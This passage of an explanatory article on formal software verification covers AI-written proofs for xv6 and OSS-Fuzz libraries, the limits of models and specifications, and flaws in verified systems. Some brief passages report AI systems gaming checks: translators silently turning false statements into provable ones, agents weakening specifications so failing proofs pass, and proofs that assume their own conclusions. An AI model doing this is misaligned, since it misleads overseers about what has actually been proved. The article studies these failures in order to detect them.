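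The main theorem limits what can appear on the console. For example, if the user types "echo hello world" at the prompt after the system starts, the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a list of errors, for instance if the kernel runs out of memory and cannot start the program. Besides a correct echo program, this requires the kernel to load the right file from disk, set up the program's memory correctly and switch between programs without corrupting either one.

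The theorem covers several other commands, including combinations that pass one program's output to another. It also covers restarts. If the user writes the word "again" to a file and restarts the machine, a command that searches the file for the letter "a" must find that word. Users can run an unproved program in a sandbox, and the console may then show anything until the next restart, but the kernel stays intact. If a user overwrites the shell program with junk, the theorem no longer covers the console, though the kernel's internal rules still hold.

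The proof is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. It took 102 days from the first idea, including the time to build the framework. It uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, as well as a bug in the official RISC-V description and another in the tool that translates that description for Lean, a different proof assistant.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich still laid out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate layers, abstractions and specifications. Their prompts to the agents totaled about three times the length of the paper. They did not have to read the 1.6 million lines, because Rocq checks that those lines prove the final theorem.

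If both of them worked on nothing else for 102 days, the labour was about 0.56 person-years, a twentieth of the 11 that seL4 took. This leaves out the cost of running the agents, and few teams know their target as well, since Kaashoek helped design xv6. seL4's proof also compares every kernel call with an abstract specification of the whole kernel, while the main xv6 theorem concerns console behaviour and a set of internal rules. But the xv6 proof includes start-up code, a file system and far more concurrency. In April 2025 Heiser did not expect anyone to verify a system really like seL4 at significantly lower cost any time soon. Even with these differences, the xv6 proof is strong evidence that the cost has fallen a long way.

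The proof does not establish progress or confidentiality. A kernel that never printed anything would satisfy the console theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator and see it respond, which shows that the theorem isn't empty, but a few successful runs do not show that the system always responds. The proof also does not rule out one process learning another's data. The theorem assumes a particular model of shared memory, so it does not apply to a processor that reorders memory accesses more freely than the model allows.

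### 239 entry points in 123 libraries

The xv6 project shows what two experts could do with one small kernel. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a broader attempt, made with the formal-methods company Theorem, that targeted libraries in OSS-Fuzz. OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes.

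To fuzz a library, a programmer writes a short test program that passes a string of bytes to one or more of the library's functions. The test implies a specification, because the program should not crash whatever the bytes are. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a project that turned such tests into theorems. The team took each test as a compiled RISC-V program and stated in Rocq that, for every input under 64 MB, it exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Claude then wrote a proof for Rocq to check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all.

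Using existing tests also avoids much of the specification work that practitioners find hard, but each theorem is only as strong as its test. If a test for a compression library compresses the input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original, the theorem covers much of the library's purpose. If the test only decompresses the input and throws the result away, the library could return the wrong data every time without violating the theorem.

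According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, roughly 1,100 times as many as people wrote for seL4. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions. The average over 239 entry points is higher, about 750,000 lines, probably because some of the programs are much larger.

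The work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, as OpenNET also reports, and Claude wrote fixes for them. The bugs included logic errors and memory errors, such as a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Anthropic says some had gone undetected for years. These libraries had already been through OSS-Fuzz, so this is good evidence that proofs can catch bugs that fuzzing misses.

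Smith's headline that Claude verified 123 libraries is too broad. The proofs cover about two entry points per library, and an entry point may exercise only a small part of the code. For example, a library that reads, edits and writes configuration files might have one fuzz test, which passes bytes to the reading function under its default settings. A proof for that test would not cover editing or writing. It also would not cover reading if an application turns on an option that the test leaves off, or frees the input while the library is still using it. Proving the whole library safe would require a much larger theorem that covers every sequence of calls an application may make.

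The model of the computer limits the result further, because it assumes that each program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V machine with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. The proofs do not cover errors that arise when threads interfere with each other, when a program loads a library while running or when the hardware malfunctions. Most people run these libraries on Intel or Arm processors, and different compilers can turn the same faulty line of C into harmless code on one machine and code that crashes on another. EconoTimes notes that the guarantee does not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

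The figure of 239 out of 239 is also not a success rate, because there were targets that Claude could not prove. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those targets alongside the proofs for targets whose code needed no changes. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the theorem is about the repaired program.

The same project included some stronger results. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, which compresses data, conforms to the published standard for the format. The estimate above of Linux's proved share omits this code, but adding even 10,000 lines for it would raise the share only from 0.04% to about 0.07%. Claude also wrote a new interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves. The team then ran 1.7 million random programs through both the new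 interpreter and CPython. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all in known edge cases.

Other researchers have started verifying CPython itself. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had agents copy its functions line by line into Lean, test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove theorems about the copy. By 9 November 2026 the agents had written 613,318 lines. They count a function only after a second agent has reviewed the work, and by then the count was 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython by their measure. The effort produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

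The 16% figure reflects a weaker kind of proof than the figures for xv6 or seL4, because the theorems are about the Lean copies, and only testing connects those copies to the C code that people run. If an agent miscopied a line in a way that affected only one rare input, the tests could miss the error and the proof would still pass. Andrews and Zhang also leave out code with "nothing to check", including memory bookkeeping, where mistakes are a common cause of crashes in C programs. Still, the method has clearly worked as a way to find bugs.

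### Why proof length is a poor measure of cost

Researchers often compare projects by their proof-to-code ratio, the number of lines of proof per line of code. The first four rows of this table use Heiser's figures. CertiKOS is another small kernel, and Ironclad is a set of secure applications together with the software they run on.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Ratio | How the proof was made |
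|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,500 | 165,000 | 19 | People, with a proof assistant |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 95,000 | 15 | People, with a proof assistant |
| SeKVM | 3,800 | 24,000 | 6 | People, with a proof assistant |
| Ironclad | 7,000 | 33,000 | 5 | People, with automatic solvers |
| xv6 | 6,657 | 1,600,000 | 240 | AI agents, with a proof assistant |

Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's ratio of proof to code at about 8 and gives this kind of overhead as the reason so little software is verified. Even for one system, the ratio depends on which line counts are used. Dividing seL4's often-quoted 200,000 lines of proof by the 7,500 lines of C that the proof covered gives 27 instead of 19.

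Heiser considers the ratio of proof to code meaningless, mainly because it leaves out what the proof establishes. For a function that sorts a list of numbers, a weak specification might require only that the output be in order and have the right length. A stronger one adds that every number in the output must come from the input, but this still allows [1, 0, 1] to become [0, 0, 1]. Full correctness also requires each number to appear as many times in the output as in the input. The code is the same in each case but the proof gets longer, so the project that proves the most has the worst ratio. The ratio also depends on the algorithm, since a fast sorting method may need several times as much code as a slow one that meets the same specification.

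Heiser also objects that proofs grow faster than the systems they describe. In a 2015 study that he cites, Matichuk and colleagues found that proof length grew with the square of the length of the formal statement. If that holds, a statement ten times as long needs a proof a hundred times as long. If the code also grows tenfold, the ratio of proof to code rises from, say, 5 to 50, even if the people writing the proof are just as skilled and efficient. The study looked only at proofs that people wrote with proof assistants, so its finding may not apply to automatic tools or AI agents.

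AI-written proofs give another reason not to judge human labour by proof length. xv6's ratio of proof to code is more than 12 times seL4's, but its proof probably took about a twentieth of the human labour. Part of the extra length comes from working with machine instructions, and agents' proofs don't need to be short if nobody has to read them. Length also varies a lot among machine-level proofs, from about 33 lines per instruction for the library program in OpenNET's example to about 183 for xv6. That gap makes sense, because the library programs run in one thread and only have to avoid crashing.

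### When the code changes

If a programmer changes the body of a proved function without changing its contract, someone has to prove that function again, but proofs about its callers still hold. Changing the contract affects every caller as well. Twelve of the practitioners Brugger and colleagues interviewed raised maintenance as a problem, and the researchers describe it as a major barrier without mature solutions. Several practitioners preferred to verify code that seldom changes, which rules out a lot of commercial software.

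Proofs can also break when the program is still correct. Automatic solvers search for a proof by trial and error, and a small change to a definition can alter the search so that it runs out of time on a claim it used to prove in seconds. Eight interviewees complained of this instability, and one described random proofs failing after a slight adjustment elsewhere.

More kinds of change can affect proofs about compiled programs. A new version of the compiler, or a different optimisation setting, can produce different instructions from the same source code. Inserting a four-byte instruction moves everything after it by four bytes and changes the distance of any jump across it. The old theorem remains true, but of a program that people no longer run. Much of the proof may be reusable if it refers to functions by name, but much less if it depends on fixed addresses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich keep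 a separate branch of xv6 for the exact version their theorems cover.

Redoing the whole proof for each release would be too slow even at the new speed. The xv6 proof took 102 days, and the Rust standard library would have gone through two releases in that time. Repairing only the affected parts should be much faster, and agents are well suited to it because they can keep trying until the checker accepts the result. But an agent can also get a failing proof to pass by weakening the specification, so someone has to review every change to the specifications, even if no one reads the proofs.

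Finally, a repaired program protects only the people who install it. If a library's maintainers reject one of Claude's fixes, or take months to release it, users keep running the version with the bug, while the proof applies to the fixed version. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, from the newsletter Strange Attractor, recommends funding AI-assisted proofs of widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines, and asks for concrete plans to get the verified code adopted.

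## Checking what abstraction leaves out

Every formal proof is about a description of a system. Even the proof of xv6, which follows individual machine instructions, relies on a mathematical model of memory and the disk. Such a description is an abstraction that keeps some of the system's behaviour and drops the rest. Most proofs would be impossibly long without it, but a valid proof can still mislead people about the real system. The model may lack a detail that matters, the code may do things the model does not allow, or the specification may differ from what people wanted. A proof checker detects none of these faults, so someone has to look for each of them separately.

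### Details missing from the model

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating. Programmers long calculated the middle of the range from position lo to position hi as (lo + hi)/2, rounded down. It is easy to prove that the result lies within the range. Since lo ≤ hi, the sum is at least 2·lo and at most 2·hi, so half of it is between lo and hi.

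Every step of the proof is correct for mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, but the machine uses integers of a fixed size. If lo and hi are both 1.5 billion, their sum is 3 billion, which doesn't fit in a signed 32-bit integer. On most machines it wraps around to 3,000,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,294,967,296. Half of that is −647,483,648, so the program looks for an item at a negative position.

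This happened in practice. Jon Bentley published a binary search with a correctness argument in the 1980s, and Joshua Bloch followed it when writing the version in Java's standard library. In 2006 Bloch reported that the overflow had been in the library for about nine years before it broke someone's program. It occurs only in lists of more than about 1.07 billion items, so ordinary tests would not have found it. The usual repair is lo + (hi − lo)/2. *Verus-SpecGym* uses this form in an example of verified code. When both positions are 1.5 billion, it gives 1.5 billion plus 0. This repair assumes that positions are never negative. If lo were −2 billion and hi were 2 billion, the subtraction would overflow.

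Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Software is Infrastructure*. They write the factorial function, which multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to n, almost identically in OCaml and Haskell, and ask for the factorial of 30. Haskell returns the correct 33-digit number, but OCaml returns 458,793,068,007,522,304, because its ordinary integers have 63 bits and the result wraps around. OCaml's answers are correct for n up to 20 and wrong from 21. A proof that treats integers as unlimited would therefore describe the Haskell program correctly, but not the OCaml one.

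A reader can check for this kind of gap by going through the numbers, events and resources in the model and asking what the real ones can do that the modelled ones cannot. For example, machine integers can overflow, messages can arrive twice, memory can run out and power can fail. A difference can be safely ignored only if someone can explain why it doesn't affect the theorem.

The harm is greatest when an attacker can cause the missing event. In 2017, WPA2 was the security standard for nearly all protected Wi-Fi networks, and researchers had proved its two main parts secure years before. These parts are a handshake, in which a phone and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key, and the encryption of the data that follows. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens then found an attack that works even on devices that follow the standard correctly.

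The attack uses a step that the proofs had left out. When the phone receives the third message, it installs the key and starts numbering its packets from the beginning. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it resends the third in case it was lost. The phone then reinstalls the same key and resets its packet numbers. An attacker can trigger this at will by blocking the fourth message.

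Resetting the numbers is dangerous because the phone encrypts each packet by combining it with a keystream, a string of bits that depends only on the key and the packet number. It combines them using "exclusive or", which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Suppose the first packet is 1010 and the keystream is 0110. The phone sends 1100. After the reset, it encrypts a second packet, 0011, with the same keystream and sends 0101. An attacker who knows or guesses the first packet can combine it with 1100 to recover the keystream, then combine the keystream with 0101 to read 0011. Some Linux and Android devices were even easier to attack because they erased the key from memory after installing it, so the repeated message made them install a key of all zeros.

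The earlier theorems remained true. The handshake proof showed that the key stays secret and that nobody can forge the messages. The attack doesn't reveal the key or the Wi-Fi password, and it doesn't forge handshake messages. But the model did not include the step where a device installs the key, so it could not express the requirement that a device install each key only once.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* describes a later model that includes what had been left out, the first one detailed enough to detect the attacks. The standard is more than three thousand pages long. The attacks appear in the model when it lacks the countermeasures that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested, and the researchers proved that the keys stay secret when certain countermeasures are in place. Anyone can use known failures to test a model in this way. If a model can't represent a failure that has already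 happened to similar systems, a proof about the model is no evidence that the real system avoids that failure.

### Whether the model matches the code

The strongest connection between a model and a program is refinement, a proof that the model allows everything the program can do. For example, a program might run a machine that hands out numbered tickets. The model keeps the set of all numbers handed out so far, and each step hands out any number that isn't in the set. The program stores only the last number, n, and hands out n + 1. An engineer connects the two by stating that the model's set always consists of the numbers from 1 to n. Since n + 1 is never in that set, the model allows every step of the program. The model never hands out the same number twice, so the program doesn't either.

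Suppose two people press the button at once, and the program reads n and stores n + 1 as two separate actions. Both requests read 7 before either stores anything, so both people get ticket 8. A refinement proof would fail because the model does not allow two people to get the same ticket. But if engineers check only the model and then write the program by hand without attempting the refinement proof, the fault can go unnoticed.

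Much industrial work with formal models is of this second kind. *SysMoBench* (2025) names Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and Oracle among the companies that use TLA+, a language devised by Leslie Lamport. TLA+ describes a system as a set of possible states and the steps between them. A model checker called TLC then explores every order in which the steps can happen, usually for a small configuration such as three servers.

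Amazon's engineers used TLA+ to check the design of DynamoDB, one of the company's databases, and found a bug that could lose data after a particular sequence of failures and recoveries. The shortest sequence that triggered it had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug, as Bernardi and colleagues note. Any program that faithfully follows a flawed design will have the same flaw, so finding such a bug is valuable even if nobody proves the code correct. But the code can still have bugs of its own when the design is correct.

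Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a database identical when servers or networks fail, shows how large that difference can be. It has both a TLA+ specification and a machine-checked proof, but TW Lim, of the testing company Antithesis, reports that the company found bugs in every implementation it tested. In the test, three servers received the same stream of random commands while the network between them kept failing, and each server computed a running checksum of the commands it had applied. If two servers had different checksums after the same number of commands, the implementation had broken Raft's central guarantee.

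The most serious bug in HashiCorp's widely used Raft implementation resembles the one in the ticket machine. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader. The published protocol assumes a server handles each message as a single step. HashiCorp's code, presumably for speed, handles the leader's routine "still here" messages separately from its main work. Suppose server A leads term 5, but the other servers have just elected B for term 6. While A is preparing to record a command, B's routine message arrives and changes A's term to 6. A labels its entry with term 6, which it doesn't lead. B may record a different command at the same position with the same label. Servers treat two entries with the same position and term as identical, so they don't detect the conflict, and their data diverge.

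Antithesis sells testing, so it benefits from showing what proofs miss, but its logs record two servers winning the election for the same term. Lim also argues that implementations written without a formal design would have had far more bugs. The TLA+ specification covers only the core of Raft and leaves out how a server that has fallen behind receives a complete copy of the data. HashiCorp's code for this step had another bug that could leave a server stuck indefinitely.

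Language models can now write a formal model directly from existing code, though this doesn't guarantee that the formal model matches the code. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case from Anthropic in which Claude formalised part of the company's own software, mostly in Lean, and the work led to 16 proposed fixes for bugs and race conditions. Even an inaccurate formal model can help find real bugs, because an engineer can confirm them in the code, but the formal model must be accurate to show that no bugs remain.

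The SysMoBench team started the benchmark after asking Claude for a TLA+ model of the Raft code in Etcd, a database that many computer clusters use to store their settings. The result compiled, ran in the model checker and looked polished. *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+* (ACM SIGOPS, 2026), written by the same team, reports that the result was essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper and had very little to do with Etcd.

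The benchmark covers eleven systems, from simple locks to distributed databases. It first checks whether a model of a system compiles and runs, then whether it conforms to recorded behaviour of the real code, and then whether it satisfies properties the system should have. The leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax, but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on the properties. They did well on the locks and badly on the distributed systems.

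One of the errors concerned ZooKeeper, which helps groups of servers elect a leader. The real code stores one vote per server, so a server's new vote replaces its old one. The AI-written model instead added each new vote to a set, so if a server switched its vote from A to B, the model kept both. The model therefore reached states that the code never reaches, and it missed the correct state, which contains only the vote for B. Another error stopped the same model from processing any message from a later election round than its own. The real code handles such messages by first moving to the later round, which happens in every election.

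If a model omits some of a program's behaviour, a safety proof may succeed even though the program is unsafe. This is more dangerous than including extra behaviour, which at worst causes spurious violations.

The 46% average applies to language models that answer directly. The same team has since built Specula, an agent that reads the code and develops the formal model over many steps. ACM SIGOPS reports that Specula gets full scores for conformance and properties on the current tasks, so poor conformance is no longer a general limit of AI. But the conformance score depends on which behaviour the team recorded.

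To measure conformance, the benchmark runs the real system and cuts the record into short pieces, each containing an action and the states before and after it. The model checker then tests whether the model allows each change. Trace checking can identify the exact action that is wrong, but it can't check code that didn't run. In one test of a lock, the program never used one of the lock's operations, so no piece of the record covered it. Simplifying the recorded states can also hide errors. If the record keeps only the length of a log and the term of its last entry, then logs with terms 1, 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 2, 3 both become "length 4, last term 3", and the check can't distinguish them.

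Differential fuzzing is another check that takes little effort. It runs the model and the program on the same random inputs and compares the results, as Anthropic's team did with its new Python interpreter. How well it works depends on the inputs. For the midpoint calculation, if lo and hi are random positive 32-bit integers, about half of all pairs overflow, so a comparison with the ideal formula would find the bug almost immediately. But if the fuzzer runs the whole binary search on lists of up to a million items, it will never find the bug.

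Mechanical translation gives a firmer connection. A tool converts the program into the prover's language by fixed rules, based on a precise definition of the programming language. Tolmach and Klaus point out that correcting a wrong rule once repairs every translation that uses it, whereas engineers have to find and fix a language model's mistake wherever it occurs. Engineers can also prove the rules correct, as CompCert's developers did for compilation. The remaining risk is that the definition of the language is wrong. The xv6 project, for example, found a bug in the official description of its processor.

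For any proof about a model, a reader should therefore ask what connects the model to the code that people run. The connection may be a refinement proof, a mechanical translation, a set of traces, random tests or only the judgement of whoever wrote the model. If it is traces or tests, the reader should also ask which parts of the code they exercised.

### Whether the specification says what people want

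A specification can be wrong even when the model is accurate. Blanchard's tutorial showed that a contradictory precondition lets a tool prove anything. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) found that some AI systems accidentally create this problem when they translate mathematics into Lean.

One of their examples starts from the equation 3ˣ = 5 and asks for 3ˣ⁺², which is 9 × 3ˣ, or 45. The researchers changed the answer to 51 and gave the false statement to Kimina, a language model trained for this kind of translation. A faithful translation would also be false, and so unprovable. But Kimina's translation declared x to be a natural number. For natural numbers, 3ˣ is 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and never 5. The assumption 3ˣ = 5 was therefore impossible, and any conclusion can be proved from an impossible assumption, including 51. When the researchers gave Kimina the correct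 statement with 45, its translation declared x to be a real number, for which the equation has a solution, about 1.465.

Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical arguments that people had checked, altered each one to make it false, and had eight AI systems translate both versions. An automatic prover then tried to prove or refute the translations. If it proved the translation of a false step, that translation had almost certainly changed the step's meaning. All four systems trained specially for translation often turned false steps into true statements, and the one best at translating correct steps generally did so most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did so much less. The method gives only a lower bound on unfaithful translations, because it misses those that change a step's meaning without changing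 whether it is true.

A likely cause is that people train these systems to produce statements that a prover can prove. Feedback from the proof assistant can have a similar effect. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs step by step and revises each translation until Lean accepts its form. Experts judged the translations unfaithful for only 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In one common pattern, a student multiplied matrices whose sizes didn't match. Lean rejects such a product, so the tool fixed the mistake to get the statement accepted.

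A statement can also become trivial if someone swaps the order of two phrases. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable range reaches a maximum. The faithful version states that there is one point x where the function is at least as large as at every point y. If the translator reverses the order, the statement becomes "for every y there is an x where the function is at least as large as at y", which is always true because x can be the same point as y. Both versions are provable, so a successful proof does not show which one the translator wrote.

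Program specifications fail in similar ways. *Verus-SpecGym* asked language models to write specifications in Verus, a verifier for Rust, for 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. It then ran each specification on concrete cases to see whether it accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected the rest. Many of the hardest cases were inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's programs. The paper illustrates the possible mistakes with the simple task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, and returning −1 if the number isn't there.

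| Mistake in the specification | Case that exposes it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Requires every item to be larger than the one before | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 is a valid list | The proof does not cover lists with repeated items |
| Doesn't require the list to be sorted | 3, 2, 3 is not a valid list | A correct binary search can fail to verify |
| Doesn't allow the answer −1 | 24 is not in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A correct program fails to verify |
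| Allows any position where the number occurs | Position 3 for the number 20, which first occurs at position 1 | A wrong program can verify |

The first and last mistakes are the most dangerous, because verification can succeed despite them, and then nobody has a reason to look again. The other two usually show up when a proof fails.

The best model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every case for 77.8% of the problems. Two other leading models managed 57.8% and 51.1%, and the open models between 21.5% and 25.5%. Newer models may do better. Faulty specifications didn't always come from failing to understand the problem. GPT-5.3 Codex could solve in Python 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. It was also unreliable at reviewing its own work, approving 49 of the 191 faulty specifications it was asked to judge.

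A larger study suggests that passing the verifier is a poor guide to quality. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 AI-written combinations of code, specification and proof. Of those that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks on the specification without a warning. One specification had the same fault as Blanchard's first specification of max. It was meant to describe finding a shortest list in a collection, but it required the result only to have the right length, not to come from the collection.

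The first of the three checks looks for empty specifications. It uses Verus to try to prove that the precondition is always false or that the postcondition is always true, and if either proof succeeds, the specification is worthless. The second check runs the specification on right and wrong examples, and it rejected 23.6% of the accepted work. The third tries to prove the specification equivalent to a reference version. Verus could prove this for only 63.2% of the specifications that passed the examples. Some of the rest are correct, since a proof can fail even when two specifications are equivalent, and the reference itself may be wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious references and found likely defects in 36. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 AI-written versions that had failed against it were found to be equivalent.

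Sometimes there is no specification to check. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating programs in Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the results on one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, because the instructions, copied from the earlier method, hadn't asked for one. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean very little. In the paper's own system, which requires every postcondition to refer to a separate specification, 11.48% of the verified programs for a set of Rust problems still failed hidden tests.

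A proof can also contain an instruction to accept something without proof, such as "assume" in Verus. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows an AI-written proof that a function correctly reports whether every number in a list is below a limit. The last step of the proof assumes that conclusion. Such instructions are useful while an engineer is working on a proof, and legitimate in the trusted base if someone declares them, but a finished proof should contain no others. They are easy to find with a text search for "assume", "admit" and "external_body" in Verus, or "sorry" in Lean.

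A reader who can't follow a proof can still test its specification. The reader should be able to name an ordinary input that satisfies every precondition. The reader can then change a correct output in a way any user would notice and check whether the postcondition rejects it. For binary search, this means trying a list with repeated items, a number that isn't in the list, and, as an output, the later position of a number that occurs twice.

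### The cost of leaving nothing out

Unlike a model that omits behaviour, abstract interpretation covers everything the program can do. But it can also include behaviour that the program can't produce, which leads to false alarms like the one that the analysis of signs raised for x − x + 1. Tracking ranges of values is more precise, but it can raise false alarms too.

Suppose a controller averages two sensor readings, giving one a weight w between 0 and 100 and the other a weight v = 100 − w. It then divides by w + v, which is always 100. An analysis that keeps only a range for each variable records that w and v are each between 0 and 100, but not that v depends on w. It therefore calculates that w + v is between 0 and 200. Because that range includes 0, the analysis warns of a possible division by zero.

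Engineers can remove this false alarm by making the analysis more precise. One way is for the tool to analyze small and large values of w separately. For w from 0 to 50, v is between 50 and 100, so the sum is at least 50. For w from 51 to 100, the sum is at least 51, so it is never zero in either case. Another way is to track the sum of w and v directly. A method called octagons does this by recording limits on the sum and difference of each pair of variables. For 10,000 variables, however, octagons need about 200 million limits, while ranges need 20,000, so in practice a tool tracks pairs only within small groups of related variables.

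The best-known success of this approach is Astrée, a tool that Patrick Cousot and other researchers in Paris began building in 2001 to find run-time errors in flight-control software. An early version gave about 1,200 false alarms on an Airbus program of 132,000 lines of C. The researchers added more precise descriptions, including octagons and a method for the digital filters that smooth sensor signals, which reduced the false alarms to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. In November 2003, Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. The analysis took less than an hour and a half on an ordinary computer and gave no false alarms. Airbus then used Astrée on the A380.

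This proof covered an entire large program already in use, but it did not show that the software flies the aircraft correctly. The program was also unusually well suited to this analysis. It didn't allocate memory while running or call functions recursively, and much of it came from control diagrams, so the same patterns repeated. The analysis needed facts about the outside world too, such as the longest time the system would run. A signed 32-bit counter that increases every hundredth of a second overflows after about 248 days, so its safety depends on how often someone restarts the computer.

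Astrée is now a commercial product of the German company AbsInt. It also handles C++ and programs with several threads, and its users include makers of aircraft, cars and nuclear control systems. Each new kind of software still requires work to reduce false alarms. The original 1,200 alarms amounted to one for every 110 lines. At that rate, the 40 million lines of the Linux source tree would produce about 364,000 alarms, and examining each for half an hour would take roughly 100 person-years in total. The later rate of 11 alarms would produce about 3,300, but the same methods are unlikely to achieve that rate on Linux because it constantly allocates memory and runs many operations at once.

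Many everyday bug-finding tools avoid this burden by reporting only likely errors. A clean report from such a tool is useful, but it doesn't prove that the code is free of errors. When a tool reports every possible error, each remaining alarm marks an operation that nobody has yet proved safe. After raising an alarm, the tool may analyze later code as if the error had not occurred, so if the error is real, the tool's conclusions about that code may not hold. The strength of the result therefore depends on how many alarms remained and how the engineers justified dismissing each one.

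## Checking how proofs of parts are joined and what they rest on

A large system has too many states to prove all at once. If ten components can each be in 100 states, together they can be in 10²⁰. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) describe this growth as the usual obstacle to model checking concurrent programs. Deductive proof has a similar difficulty, because without contracts the proof of a function has to follow every function it calls. Engineers therefore use modular verification, in which they prove each part separately against its contract and combine the results.

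### Joining two proofs

If part 1 guarantees G whenever A holds, and part 2 guarantees A, then together they guarantee G. For example, a binary search finds any word in a list (G) if the list is in order (A), and a sorting routine guarantees that the list is in order. So a program that sorts a list and then searches it will find any word the list contains.

The rule works only if A means the same thing in both contracts. Suppose the sorting routine ignores capitals and produces "apple, Banana, cherry", while the search compares the numeric codes of letters, in which every capital comes before every small letter. To find "apple", the search first checks the middle word, "Banana". In its ordering "apple" comes later, so it discards everything up to "Banana", checks only "cherry", and reports that "apple" is missing. Each routine satisfies its own contract. A proof tool that handled both contracts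 together would reject the join, but if separate teams use separate tools, a person has to notice the difference.

Contracts can also contradict each other. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build verified programs, reports six groups of specifications that no program could satisfy together. A proof that assumes all the specifications in such a group is as worthless as one with a contradictory precondition.

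Parts often depend on each other. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the example of two processes that find the greatest common divisor of a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. Starting from 18 and 12, they reach 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, so the answer is 6.

Suppose the process that changes a first copies b, then compares a with the copy and subtracts the copy from a. If b could fall from 12 to 6 in between, the process would subtract 12 instead of 6. The other process prevents this because it changes b only when b is larger than a. But if the other process also works from a copy, its proof must assume that a changes only when a is larger than b, so each proof relies on the other.

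Whether such circular reasoning is valid depends on the property. In a smaller example from the same paper, two variables, c and d, start at 0. One process repeatedly sets c to the value of d, and another repeatedly sets d to the value of c. The first process keeps c at 0 as long as d stays at 0, and the second does the same for d. It is correct to conclude that both stay at 0 forever, because one would have to change first, and at that moment the other would still be 0.

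The argument fails if "always 0" is replaced with "eventually 1". The first process then guarantees that c eventually becomes 1 if d does, and the second guarantees that d eventually becomes 1 if c does. Combining these guarantees in the same way would show that both variables reach 1, but in fact they stay at 0. Neither process violates its guarantee at any particular moment, because each is still waiting for the other.

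Abadi and Lamport repair the rule by requiring each part to keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than its assumption holds. For properties that can only fail at a definite moment, the proof can then go one step at a time, showing that if every guarantee has held so far, every guarantee also holds at the next step. Proving progress requires an argument that doesn't depend on this circular reasoning, such as showing that some quantity keeps decreasing. In the divisor example, a + b falls from 30 to 18 to 12, and it can't fall forever because both numbers stay positive. That argument is about the two processes together, and it also assumes that each of them keeps getting a turn to run.

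### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined how well such joins hold up in real code, using three research systems whose implementations had machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep identical copies of a service on several machines, IronFleet with the MultiPaxos protocol and Verdi with Raft. Chapar stores data on several machines so that a user who sees the effect of a change should also see its cause. The systems ranged from 20,000 to 54,000 lines, including proofs.

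The researchers read the code and specifications and wrote a tool that made the network and disk misbehave in ways the operating system permits. They also checked whether bugs from one system, or from well-known unverified systems, occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the proved part to the operating system | 11 | The server crashes when only part of a request arrives |
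| Verification tools | 3 | The tool accepts any program after the prover crashes |
| Specifications | 2 | The specification lets a server carry out one request twice |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

One bug in Verdi shows how a join can fail. Verdi's proof covers a server that receives complete requests, one at a time. A layer of unproved code turns network data into these requests. Clients send the data over TCP, which delivers bytes in order but doesn't mark where one message ends and the next begins. The system call recv returns whatever data has arrived so far, which may be only part of a message.

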